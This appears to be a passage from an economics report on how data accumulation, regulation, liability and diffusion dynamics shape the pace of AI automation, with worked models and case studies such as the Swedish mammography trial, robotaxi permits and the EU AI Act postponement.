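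A firm can supply information that a model lacks by including the relevant files with each task, instead of training the model on them. This works well for facts in a document but badly for judgement that nobody has written down.

### A model in which work produces data

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which the supply of task-specific data determines the course of automation. The economy combines many tasks into one final product. The elasticity of substitution, σ (not the logistic function of earlier sections), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If a task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, demand for it falls by about σ% relative to the other. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, like designing a bridge and pouring its concrete.

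People are equally productive at every task. The productivity of capital, which includes computers and robots, depends on the data for the task:

ψᵢ = fᵢ · Dᵢ^η, with η between 0 and 1

Dᵢ is the stock of data on task i, and fᵢ is higher for tasks where data are more useful or accumulate faster, for example because results are easy to check. The exponent η sets the returns to data. Doubling the data raises productivity by 15% when η is 0.2, the value in the paper's simulations, and by 41% when η is 0.5.

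Data are a by-product of work:

Dᵢ(t) = Dᵢ(0) + all output of task i since time 0

Output counts as data whether a person or a machine produced it, and data never lose their value. People who do a task that machines can't yet do cheaply are therefore creating the data that will later allow machines to replace them.

In this model, firms give each task to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine, so automation depends on cost as well as capability. People may keep doing a task that a machine could do, because the computing power is worth more in other uses.

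### The condition for full automation

Suppose that machines do two tasks with the same f, and that one task has twice as much data as the other. Its machines are more productive, so its product is cheaper and the economy uses more of it. The ratio of the two tasks' outputs is (D₁/D₂)^(ση), and output is also new data. If σ is 0.5 and η is 0.2, the data-rich task generates only 7% more new data than the other (2^0.1 times as much), so its twofold lead shrinks. If σ is 5.5, it generates 2.14 times as much and its lead grows.

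The dividing line is where ση equals 1. Farboodi and colleagues prove that machines eventually do every task if

σ ≤ 1/η

Automation becomes complete unless tasks replace one another so easily that a lead in data reinforces itself. The threshold for σ is 1/η, or 5 when η is 0.2. It is always above 1, so complementary tasks fall below it whatever the returns to data. As machines improve at the tasks they already do, complementary tasks become the bottleneck, capital becomes cheaper relative to labour, and using machines for the next task becomes profitable. At σ = 1/η, the paper's formula for the long-run balance of data divides by zero, so the result is more reliable below the threshold than at it.

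Above the threshold, if tasks differ enough in f, capital concentrates in the tasks it does best. Automation stops short of 100% and can even decline. Wages then grow without limit, whereas they level off in the economy that automates every task.

### Why the last tasks take so long

The speed result is easiest to follow if all tasks are alike. Let K be the amount of capital, L the amount of labour and s the share of tasks that people still do. Once s is small, the model gives approximately:

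s = L / (K·D^η) and dD/dt = K·D^η

If K is fixed, D grows in proportion to t^(1/(1−η)), and s therefore falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)). Proposition 4 of the paper proves that the same exponent holds when tasks differ, provided σ is below 1/η. The whole path looks roughly like this:

s(t) = s₀ · (1 + t/τ)^(−η/(1−η))

Here τ is roughly the time it takes for new data to outgrow the initial stock. Until then, automation advances at a nearly constant speed, which can be fast. In one of the paper's simulations, machines do about 95% of tasks before the slowdown becomes obvious. After that, the share of tasks not yet automated falls as a power law. Each halving of that share requires the total elapsed time to grow by a fixed factor, whereas an exponential decline would halve it in a fixed time. With η at 0.2, the exponent is one quarter, so the factor is 16.

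For a numerical case, suppose that people do 20% of tasks at the start and that τ is ten years.

| Year | η = 0.2 | η = 0.37 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 16.8% | 13.4% | 10% |
| 30 | 14.1% | 9.0% | 5% |
| 70 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| 150 | 10% | 4.0% | 1.3% |

In the first column, the next halving, to 5%, would come in year 2,550.

The middle column uses the data exponent from the re-estimated Chinchilla law. Farboodi and colleagues base their productivity equation on such laws by assuming that productivity on a task is the reciprocal of the model's loss, perhaps raised to some power. They call this assumption substantial. However, the Chinchilla law describes pre-training on general text, and nobody knows whether an insurer's thousandth disputed claim improves a model as much as the exponent implies. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect a tail,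 but little indication of its length.

The share in the table is also a share of tasks, not of jobs or hours. Everyone in the model stays employed, and the whole workforce moves to the tasks that have not been automated.

### When data from one task help with another

So far each task has learned only from its own data. Farboodi and colleagues then add spillovers, with weights W(i,j) for how much data from task j help with task i:

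effective data for task i = W(i,1)·D₁ + W(i,2)·D₂ + …

If chains of spillovers link every task to every other, automation becomes complete for any σ and any η. In simulations with complementary tasks, stronger spillovers give automation a one-time boost but leave its slow long-run pace unchanged.

Spillovers matter more for the order of automation. The paper divides the economy into a data-rich core, such as software, and a data-poor periphery. Data from the core mostly improve machines in the core, and little reaches the rest. If c is the core's share of tasks, machines enter the periphery once their productivity there, relative to a person's, reaches:

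(L·c / (K·(1 − c)))^(1/σ) · ψ_core^((σ−1)/σ)

Farboodi and colleagues stress that a more productive core can delay this moment by attracting capital. The last exponent determines whether it does. If σ is 2, a fourfold rise in the core's productivity doubles the hurdle for the periphery. If σ is 0.5, a doubling of the core's productivity halves the hurdle. Better coding models would therefore delay automation elsewhere only if the two kinds of work are substitutes. If they are complements, the shortage of everything except software draws machines into the periphery.

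Experiments on reinforcement learning suggest that spillovers between fields are uneven in practice. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models got better at mathematics, coding and science when they trained in other fields, while logic, simulation and work with tables improved mainly when models trained on them directly. The paper attributes this to models having seen far more mathematics, code and science in pre-training. *When Domains Interact* (2026) similarly found that training on puzzles raised puzzle accuracy to around 30%, while training on anything else barely helped. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that skills carried over between mathematics and code, but found little sign that they carried over to less structured fields. These fields are much narrower than whole occupations, and larger models may generalise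 better.

### What changes when capital grows

The power law depends on a fixed stock of capital. When Farboodi and colleagues let households save and invest, automation becomes complete at a finite date and output becomes infinite. More data raise output, households invest some of that output in more machines, and the machines produce more data. The data stock, D, then grows at least as fast as D^(1+η), so its percentage growth rate keeps rising. No real economy can produce infinite output, so something the model leaves out, such as land or energy, would have to limit growth first.

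The two equations for identical tasks also cover a less extreme case, in which capital grows by a constant percentage each year. People's share of tasks, s, then falls in proportion to K^(−1/(1−η)), which is an exponential decline. With η at 0.2 and capital growing 3% a year, the share halves about every 19 years. If capital doubled every year, it would halve in less than ten months. The very long tail therefore depends on the assumption that the economy cannot add machines, and AI companies are adding computing power quickly. The long tail may still describe work that needs robots, if robots remain scarce.

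### Data that wear out or never start

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that data last forever. In *No Last Mile*, Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) assume instead that the capability built from human data declines as products, rules and standards change. For example, an insurer's old settlements are a poor guide after a court has reinterpreted the policy. As long as this decline continues, some people have to keep checking AI's work and supplying new examples. In the paper's calibration, they make up 5% to 7% of all labour in the long run, but that figure depends on the chosen parameters and isn't a measurement. Similarly, if data in the model of Farboodi and colleagues lost a fixed percentage of their value each year and capital stayed fixed, the stock of data would stop growing once new data only replaced the losses, and automation would stop short of 100%.

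A task may also have too few data for a machine to do it at all. Farboodi and colleagues model this "cold start" by subtracting a constant C from productivity, so that a machine can do nothing until its effective data reach (C/f)^(1/η). With η at 0.2, doubling C raises the required data 32-fold. Production doesn't generate data for such tasks as a by-product, and AI companies pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to create them. *Human Labor Behind AI*, a conference paper, describes this as a shift from simple, low-paid labelling to work that draws on expert judgement.

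AI could even lower the quality of the data that work produces as a by-product. *The AI Skill Trap* models workers who learn by doing. In the model, data quality gradually declines as workers leave more tasks to AI, and no individual has a reason to take that into account.

### Recording people at work

The model also assumes that somebody records the work and shares the data freely. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 OECD survey in which 75% of US firms said they collected data on their workers through monitoring tools, and 90% of those firms gave workers no way to opt out. Most firms set up this monitoring to supervise staff, so much of the data may be useless for training, such as logs that record when someone was typing but not why they rejected a claim.

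In April 2026, Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, which recorded its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements in an attempt to collect better data. The company argued that its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme (Business Standard, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). They worried about passwords and immigration documents, and some feared that they were training their replacements. Meta first let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. On 22 June, Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* that Meta had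 suspended the programme, and the suspension was still in force in September. Meta hasn't said whether it trained any model on the data.

Workers can also resist quietly. Cullen and colleagues showed survey participants a video about what AI can do at work. For a randomly chosen group, the video added that employers can train such systems on monitoring data. People in this group who had useful information in private messages or their own AI prompts were about 6% less willing to share it with their employer than the other participants who had such information. The group was also 10% more likely to accept a pay cut in return for a ban on monitoring. These are modest effects on what people say they would do. Workers who saw a colleague lose a job to a system trained on recordings might react more strongly.

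Payment could help. Of the group that learned about training, 70% wanted the right to sell their own data. Cullen and colleagues use a model to show why individual sales may backfire. If workers' data are close substitutes, a firm that has bought from some of them hardly needs the rest, so the price collapses and everyone's bargaining position weakens. In their model, collective ownership avoids this and leaves workers with no reason to hold back what they know.

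### Whether data-rich jobs come first

Patterns of AI use fit the idea that data-rich work is automated first. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) matched conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2024 and January 2025 to occupations. Computing and mathematical work accounted for 37.2% of the conversations, and physical work accounted for the smallest share. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) used public chat data and found that AI use was highest in finance, computer science and the arts. But code is also easy to check, and programmers are quick to try new software, so neither study isolates the effect of data.

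Somerstep and colleagues also tested a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, on simulated tasks from nine occupations. It usually followed the right overall procedure but often got details wrong, such as which software tool to call. A new employee who knows the profession but not the firm makes similar mistakes.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) estimates how feasible it would be to train AI for each job through reinforcement learning. A language model scored 17,951 tasks on eight criteria, including whether a program or another AI could check the result and whether developers could simulate the setting cheaply. Tasks that need a body, 43.9% of the total, scored zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, computing occupations averaged 56.1, office support 53.2 and construction 7.6. These scores are an AI's judgement, and nobody has checked them by training a model on each task,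 though two other language models produced very similar rankings.

The index is also evidence against a strong link between how much public text a job has and how early it is automated. Insurance claims clerks score 70.2, even though their best records are private. Power plant operators also score high, because although their work produces little text, its outcomes can be measured and developers can simulate it. An AI system that practises in a simulator generates its own data, so a job with little data today can still be automated early.

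The MIT study of ordinary work tasks is stronger counter-evidence because its judges rated actual answers. General models did much better on the paperwork and advice in repair jobs than on legal work, even though law has an enormous amount of public text. If the supply of public data decided the order of automation, you would expect the reverse. The results suggest that a general model often needs no special training once it has the right files. But the examples included those files, so the results don't show how well a model performs without them. A direct test would compare one model's performance on the same firm's tasks without the firm's records, with them, and after training on them.

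### Driving and robotics

Developers of self-driving cars had to gather their data from scratch. The web has plenty of advice on driving but very few recordings that match what a driver saw to what the driver did with the wheel and pedals, so developers sent out sensor-equipped cars with human drivers. Farboodi and colleagues cite the industry as one where data already accumulate with production, since every trip adds more.

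Rare events make driving data slow to collect. If a car meets a certain hazard once every 100,000 miles, a developer who wants 1,000 examples needs 100 million miles of driving. That would take 1,000 cars two years, with each car driving 50,000 miles a year. Simulation can multiply the examples if the developer knows what to simulate. Developers also face the separate obstacle of getting permits.

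Useful data is harder to collect for robots that work with their hands than for self-driving cars. People already drive, so developers can collect data by adding sensors to ordinary cars, but people wash dishes and fit pipes without sensors on their fingers. Developers can have people steer robots by remote control, which takes at least an hour of labour for each hour of data, or they can use video. Farboodi and colleagues cite surgical tasks as an example of physical work that AI is learning to imitate from video. Video is far cheaper and more plentiful, but it shows only where a hand moves, not how hard it grips.

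## How regulation delays or prevents automation

A company that has built a self-driving car still needs permission to carry passengers in it without a human driver. Some rules only delay automation, shifting its S-curve to the right, and it then spreads much as it would have without them. Others reserve part of the work for people, which lowers the curve's ceiling for as long as the rule lasts.

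### Delays and lower ceilings

Suppose that, without regulation, machines would take over an industry's tasks along a logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

A is the share of tasks automated by year t, K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and m is the year of the inflection point. Let K be 80%, r 0.5 and m 8. A rule that delays all automation by four years raises m to 12. A rule that reserves half of the automatable tasks for people lowers K to 40%.

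| Year | No regulation | Four-year delay | Half the tasks reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 8 | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| 12 | 70% | 40% | 35% |
| 16 | 79% | 70% | 39% |
| 20 | 80% | 79% | 40% |

The delay looks like the stricter rule for the first 11 years, but in total it keeps only 3.2 years' worth of the industry's work (80% times four years) from being automated. The lower ceiling eventually leaves an extra 40% of the work to people every year, so by year 16 its total is larger and still growing. Early figures therefore can't show whether a rule will hold automation back for a few years or permanently.

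Most regulation that affects automation works through one of six mechanisms:

| Mechanism | How it works | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | The developer must first show a regulator that the product is safe | Delay, which may recur with each major version |
| Occupational licensing | Only a licensed person may do certain tasks | Lower ceiling |
| Required human sign-off | A person must check or approve each result | Lower ceiling |
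| Liability | Someone has to pay for the machine's mistakes | Delay until mistakes are rare enough, or a lower ceiling if they never are |
| Privacy and data rules | Developers and firms may not freely collect or combine records | Mostly delay |
| Ban | Nobody may use AI for the purpose | Ceiling of zero while the ban lasts |

Liability can delay automation for years, because it raises the success rate that AI must reach before firms save money by leaving its work unchecked. In the simple projection from the MIT study of ordinary work tasks, if damages raise the cost of a failure from 9 to 99 times the saving from a success, AI reaches the required rate more than eight years later.

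### Medical devices and who pays for them

In the United States, a company needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell AI software as a medical device. An FDA notice lists three routes. A 510(k) clearance requires evidence that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for the highest-risk devices.

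The FDA has continued to authorise AI devices under these requirements. IntuitionLabs, a software company, reports that the agency's public list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, the newest from late June. The list had 1,451 at the end of 2025, so the FDA authorised roughly 160 devices in half a year. But 76% of the devices authorised by the end of 2025 were for radiology. A study covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found few devices for many of the specialties that do much of the country's clinical work.

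None of the AI-based medical devices authorised by the FDA uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), so the kind of AI that has improved fastest had not been through the authorisation process. The reason isn't clear from the count. The FDA may be slow to accept such products, companies may not have applied, or they may have designed their products to fall outside the legal definition of a device.

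An authorised medical device can still fail to spread because nobody pays for it. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, sets doctors' fees partly by how much work a service takes and what the practice spends on it. Software that does some of the doctor's work fits poorly into this formula. If fees fall whenever software saves a doctor time, clinics have little reason to buy it. In its 2026 fee rule, Medicare was still seeking comments on how to pay for software as a service, according to HFMA, an association for healthcare finance managers.

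### The Swedish mammography trial

Clinical trials account for some of the years of delay. In traditional Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

The trial enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. The main result came out in January 2026, nearly five years after enrollment began.

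Much of this wait was unavoidable because the main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. To show that AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening, the study had to rule out an increase of 20% or more in that rate.

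Interval cancers are so rare that this required a huge trial. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a ratio of 0.88. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval gives:

0.88 × e^(±1.96·√(1/82 + 1/93)) = 0.65 to 1.18

The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20. With half as many women and the same rates, it would have been about 1.34, and the trial would have failed to show that AI support was safe enough. A faster regulator could not have reduced the number of women the trial needed. A hospital worried about missed cancers would also want this evidence even if no law required it.

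In the trial, screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI support did not lead to more false alarms. Radiologists did 44% less reading. But the trial tested the version of the software in use in 2021 and 2022. If regulators demanded a new trial of this kind for every major version, hospitals would always be using AI about five years old.

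Sweden allowed regions to use AI in breast cancer screening before the final result of a trial was available. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, said many regions had already started to do so. She described the bar as rather low, since a clinic mainly has to connect the software to its existing IT systems.

The number of radiologists who must read each image limits how much labour AI can save. The table compares Sweden with two programmes in which AI has also helped radiologists.

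| Programme | Readings per mammogram without AI | Minimum with AI | Largest possible saving in readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish trial | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Germany | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The trial's 44% was thus close to the most that its design allowed. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that the German programme requires two independent radiologists. AI can make each reading there faster or better, but it can't replace one. In the South Korean study, one radiologist read each image, and AI support raised the detection rate by 13.8%. The same technology can therefore remove almost half of the readings in one country and none in another.

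People may not need to read every image. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews a trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval of 93% to 104%. Radiologists in the trial still discussed suspicious cases before recalling a woman, so it didn't test screening without people. But the result suggests that people still read images at least partly because of rules, caution and trust, rather than limits in the software.

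### Robotaxi permits

Robotaxi rules in Arizona and California allow a rough comparison between permissive and strict regulation. Arizona requires companies to do little more than certify that their cars meet the state's requirements, while California requires permits from two agencies, one for the vehicles and one for carrying paying passengers. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, but didn't get permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023.

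Regulation can't explain the whole 34-month gap. San Francisco's streets are harder to drive on, and Waymo only began running driverless cars there in March 2022, at first for its own employees. It received permission to charge for driverless rides 17 months later. Waymo used some of that time to improve its service, so the need for that last permit probably delayed paid rides by less than 17 months.

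Regulators can also suspend permits they have already granted. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The suspension was supposed to be temporary, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Waiting for a permit may also slow the technology. If driving produces the data that improve the software, as in the model of Farboodi and colleagues, a company that can't expand also improves its software more slowly. Tests with a safety driver make up for some of this, though they cost more per mile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey in which experts expected deployment of self-driving vehicles to remain limited in 2030. Their reasons included regulatory pushback, cultural resistance and the need for infrastructure.

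### Legal advice and therapy

Every US state restricts who may practise law, and software that gives legal advice can violate these rules. In January 1999, a federal court in Texas ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for preparing wills and contracts, amounted to unauthorised practice of law. The state legislature soon changed the law to permit such programs if they carry a clear statement that they are not a substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court lifted the ban that June.

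Licensing rules now mostly affect who deals with the client. A lawyer may use AI to search documents or write a first draft, but a company without lawyers takes a legal risk if it sells tailored advice from a chatbot. People may also handle their own legal affairs, so someone can draft a lease with a chatbot instead of hiring a lawyer. Licensing therefore limits automation within the profession more than automation of legal work as a whole.

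Illinois set a stricter limit for mental health care in August 2025. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing. The law doesn't cover self-help materials, and it can hardly stop people from telling a general-purpose chatbot about their problems. It therefore prevents almost all automation of services sold as therapy in Illinois, but people may still use AI as a substitute on a much larger scale.

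In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, so a company that operates nationwide still has to check each state's rules.

### Credit decisions and the EU's postponed rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include stand-alone AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Providers of such systems have to manage risks, document how the system works, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. A lender can still use software for most of the work of assessing credit, so these duties mainly delay automation and add to its cost.

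In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The regulation gives two main reasons for the later date. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply and the national authorities that oversee compliance were both late, and keeping the old date would have raised costs without good reason. A company may well keep its product off the market if it must meet a requirement before anyone has defined how to meet it, so a missing standard can delay automation as much as a strict one.

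The amendment also clarifies a grace period for older systems. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the new date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Firms therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid major improvements afterwards. AI developers replace their models every few months, so they may gain little from the grace period unless they let their products become outdated. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

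Some changes lighten the rules permanently. The European Union exempted machinery from most of the AI Act and plans to add equivalent safety requirements to its machinery law. It also allowed more companies to use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias. They may do this only if other data won't suffice, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

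Other rules still apply to lenders while the AI Act is postponed. The EU's general data protection law, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include cases where the person explicitly consents, but even then the applicant can ask for a human to review the decision. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as a purely automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

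A country can also regulate AI without a general AI law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the UK told its existing regulators to lightly regulate AI where people use it. Existing sector rules then matter more than rules written specifically for AI. This approach avoids a new layer of approval, but the government acknowledged that regulators might overlap or contradict one another.

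### How many years regulation adds

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often take another three to five years to come into widespread use in healthcare. By comparison, AI coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of their release.

The three to five years cover regulatory approval, connecting the system to clinical work and training doctors. The report doesn't split the total, so it is only an upper limit, and probably a loose one, on the delay from approval. Subtracting the coding figure from the healthcare figure wouldn't isolate the effect of regulation either, because the healthcare period starts when a system does well in research, while the coding period starts when a product goes on sale. Hospitals also differ from software teams in much more than their legal obligations.

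Even a delay of a few years is long compared with the pace of AI progress. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, time horizons would grow more than a hundredfold in four years. Medical AI may improve at a different rate from software agents, but if its capability keeps rising quickly, approval delays will widen the gap between the best AI in laboratories and the AI that patients encounter. If capability levels off, that gap will close within a few years.

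A better estimate would come from comparing similar places that changed their rules at different times. The robotaxi example is a weak version of this because it covers only two cities and one company. A stronger study could track reading hours in screening programmes as they drop the requirement for a second radiologist, and compare them with hours in programmes that keep it.

### When nobody knows who is liable

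*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and co-authors, 2025) helps explain why professionals hold back from using AI even when the law permits it. It reports interviews with 16 practitioners and researchers in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector in the United States. Several said that uncertainty about who would be held responsible for a mistake discourages use. In medicine, for example, it might be the clinician, the hospital or the company that made the model.

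One medical interviewee said that doctors carry expensive malpractice insurance and would not want an algorithm to direct them "unless they're going to take the liability away". Some AI vendors promise to compensate law firms for a chatbot's errors, but another interviewee said the client still holds the lawyer solely responsible.

Suppose that AI saves a hospital $30 per case and that one case in 1,000 leads to $20,000 in damages, an average of $20 per case. Automation then produces a net gain of $10 per case. But if the hospital keeps the savings while the doctor pays the damages, the doctor loses $20 per case and refuses to use the AI. If the law makes the hospital liable instead, the hospital gains $10 per case and adopts it. A clear rule that puts liability on whoever benefits can therefore speed up automation without changing the total liability.

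In the interviews, liability did not always determine whether organizations used AI. Lawyers can get into serious trouble if software misses a relevant document, yet participants reported that law firms commonly use AI to search evidence. Hospitals seldom used similar tools to search patients' histories. However, only two interviewees worked in law, and the researchers found some participants through others' recommendations, so the study is more useful for identifying reasons for using or not using AI than for measuring how common those reasons are.

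### A model that caps automation by risk

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, tried to turn such obstacles into numbers. They broke 923 US occupations down into 2,087 work activities and had four language models score each one. The technical score runs from 0 to 3. The risk score runs from 1 to 5, where 3 means a moderate loss such as losing a client, 4 means a severe one such as a lawsuit, and 5 means danger to life or the end of the business. The two scores together determine an automation index:

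| Technical score | Risk 1–2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: text and data only | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2: AI needs tools such as web search | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1: AI needs links to older systems or hardware | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0: a person is necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A task gets the lowest index of any activity in it. If four activities in a task score 1.0 and one scores 0, the whole task scores 0, although the average would be 0.8. An occupation's index is the average of its tasks, weighted by their importance. Only 41 occupations, or 4.4%, reach 0.6, and data scientists score highest, at 0.71. Just over half score below 0.3.

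Gao and Huang chose the caps themselves and call them heuristic. To test the caps, they recalculated the index for a business world that tolerates more risk and for a strictly regulated one. The ranking of occupations hardly changed, correlating with the original at 0.99 and 0.98. This supports using the index to compare how exposed different jobs are, but it doesn't validate the index's absolute values.

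If half of an occupation's work is text-based with little risk and the other half is text-based with a risk of 4, the occupation's index is 0.5 under strict regulation, 0.65 in the main version and 0.85 when firms tolerate more risk. The predicted amount of automation could change by more than half even if the ranking of occupations stayed the same.

The risk scores are uncertain as well. The researchers had 31 experts rate 100 of the activities. The experts' technical scores agreed closely with the models' (a correlation of 0.88), but for risk the correlation was only 0.53 among managers and legal experts and 0.57 among technologists. On the activities that the models disagreed about most, the managers' and legal experts' risk ratings were on average 0.35 points higher than the models'. Because the scores are rounded, a difference of this size can greatly change an activity's index. An activity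 with an average risk of 3.25 rounds to 3 and can have an index of 0.7. Adding 0.35 makes it 3.6, which rounds to 4 and caps the index at 0.3. Gao and Huang chose not to make this adjustment, arguing that the caps already allow for people's caution.

A low index does not necessarily reflect legal risk either. Dishwashers score zero, surely because their work is physical, since their mistakes rarely lead to lawsuits. The technical score also gives a zero to work that needs "critical moral and legal final decisions", so this measure of what AI can do already includes part of the legal obstacle.

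The cap of zero for the most dangerous work is the hardest to defend. Driving can kill people, yet Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver. A missed cancer can also be fatal, yet the Swedish trial removed 44% of the readings, though it didn't automate the whole task. In both cases, regulators or clinics judged the evidence on safety instead of refusing automation because an error could be fatal. Gao and Huang expect their caps to no longer hold if AI becomes reliable enough in such settings. They present the index as a measure of relative vulnerability in 2026, not a forecast of job losses.

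### Informal use and barriers other than the law

People often start using AI before their regulator or employer has decided what to permit. The FDA had authorised no device based on a language model by September 2026, but in an earlier year a clinician told Yu and Talwalkar about a hospital-wide launch of a secure language model for staff to try. A doctor can ask such a system to simplify a letter or suggest possible diagnoses even if nobody has sold it as a medical device. However, informal use mostly augments people's work rather than automating it. A hospital that wants to remove the doctor from a decision has to do so openly, and the rules then apply in full.

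Removing a rule may also change little if something else is preventing automation. Yu and Talwalkar reviewed ten earlier papers on why organisations adopt AI, and all ten mentioned problems with data quality or availability. Five mentioned a lack of data governance and regulation, which means those organisations wanted clearer rules, not fewer. Several of their interviewees complained that AI tools fitted badly into their existing work, and firms in surveys often rank other barriers above regulation. A hospital may leave a fully approved system unused because opening it takes a busy doctor two extra minutes per patient.

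## How new technologies spread through an economy

Even when a technology works and is legal, firms adopt it at very different times. The share of firms that have adopted it usually rises along an S-curve. Economists have three main explanations for this shape, and each implies a different way to speed up AI adoption.

### Learning from other users

In the simplest model, firms adopt a technology after hearing about it from firms that already use it. The American economist Edwin Mansfield proposed this in 1961 to explain how industrial machinery spread. Let P be the share of firms that have adopted. If firms meet at random, the chance that a meeting brings together a user and a non-user is proportional to P(1 − P), so:

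dP/dt = rP(1 − P)

This is Verhulst's equation with a ceiling of 100%. Diffusion is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few non-users remain. David (2003) points out in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* that the model assumes the technology is equally good for everyone from the start, so people delay adopting it only because they lack information about it.

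The parameter r determines how long diffusion takes. On any logistic curve with ceiling K, the ratio P/(K − P) grows exponentially at rate r. It equals 1/9 at 10% of the ceiling and 9 at 90%, so it has to grow 81-fold in between. If T is the time this takes:

e^(rT) = 81, so T = ln(81)/r ≈ 4.39/r

Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes ten years when r is 0.44 and about five when r is 0.9. This time doesn't depend on K, so it is the same whether the technology ends up in a fifth of firms or in all of them. The formula leaves out the years before adoption reaches 10% of the ceiling. At r = 0.44, going from 1% to 10% of the ceiling takes another five and a half years.

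### Influence from outside

In 1969, the marketing researcher Frank Bass added influences other than existing users, such as advertising:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The outside influence, p, acts from the first day, while the imitation term, qF, grows with the number of users. If q is zero, adoption is fastest at the start and then slows, so there is no S-curve. If p is zero, the equation becomes the logistic one, which doesn't account for the first users.

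Marketing studies of consumer products have found averages of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. Doubling each in turn has different effects:

| Values | Years until half have adopted | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.03, q = 0.38 | 6.6 | 9.5 |
| p doubled | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| q doubled | 4.2 | 5.2 |

More publicity mainly makes diffusion start earlier. Stronger imitation also makes the curve much steeper.

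### Waiting until it pays

David developed another explanation while studying the mechanical reaper, which spread slowly among grain farmers in the American Midwest before the Civil War. In this account, news of the machine was not enough. A reaper costs the same whether it cuts ten acres or a hundred, so it pays only on a large enough farm. If a technology costs c a year and saves v per acre, or per unit of output, a firm gains by adopting it once its size exceeds a threshold:

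s* = c/v

For example, a reaper that cost $20 a year and saved 50 cents an acre would pay for itself on farms with more than 40 acres of grain. At $10 a year, it would pay for itself on farms with more than 20. According to David, more farmers bought reapers as the machines became cheaper relative to labour and as Cyrus McCormick improved his original design.

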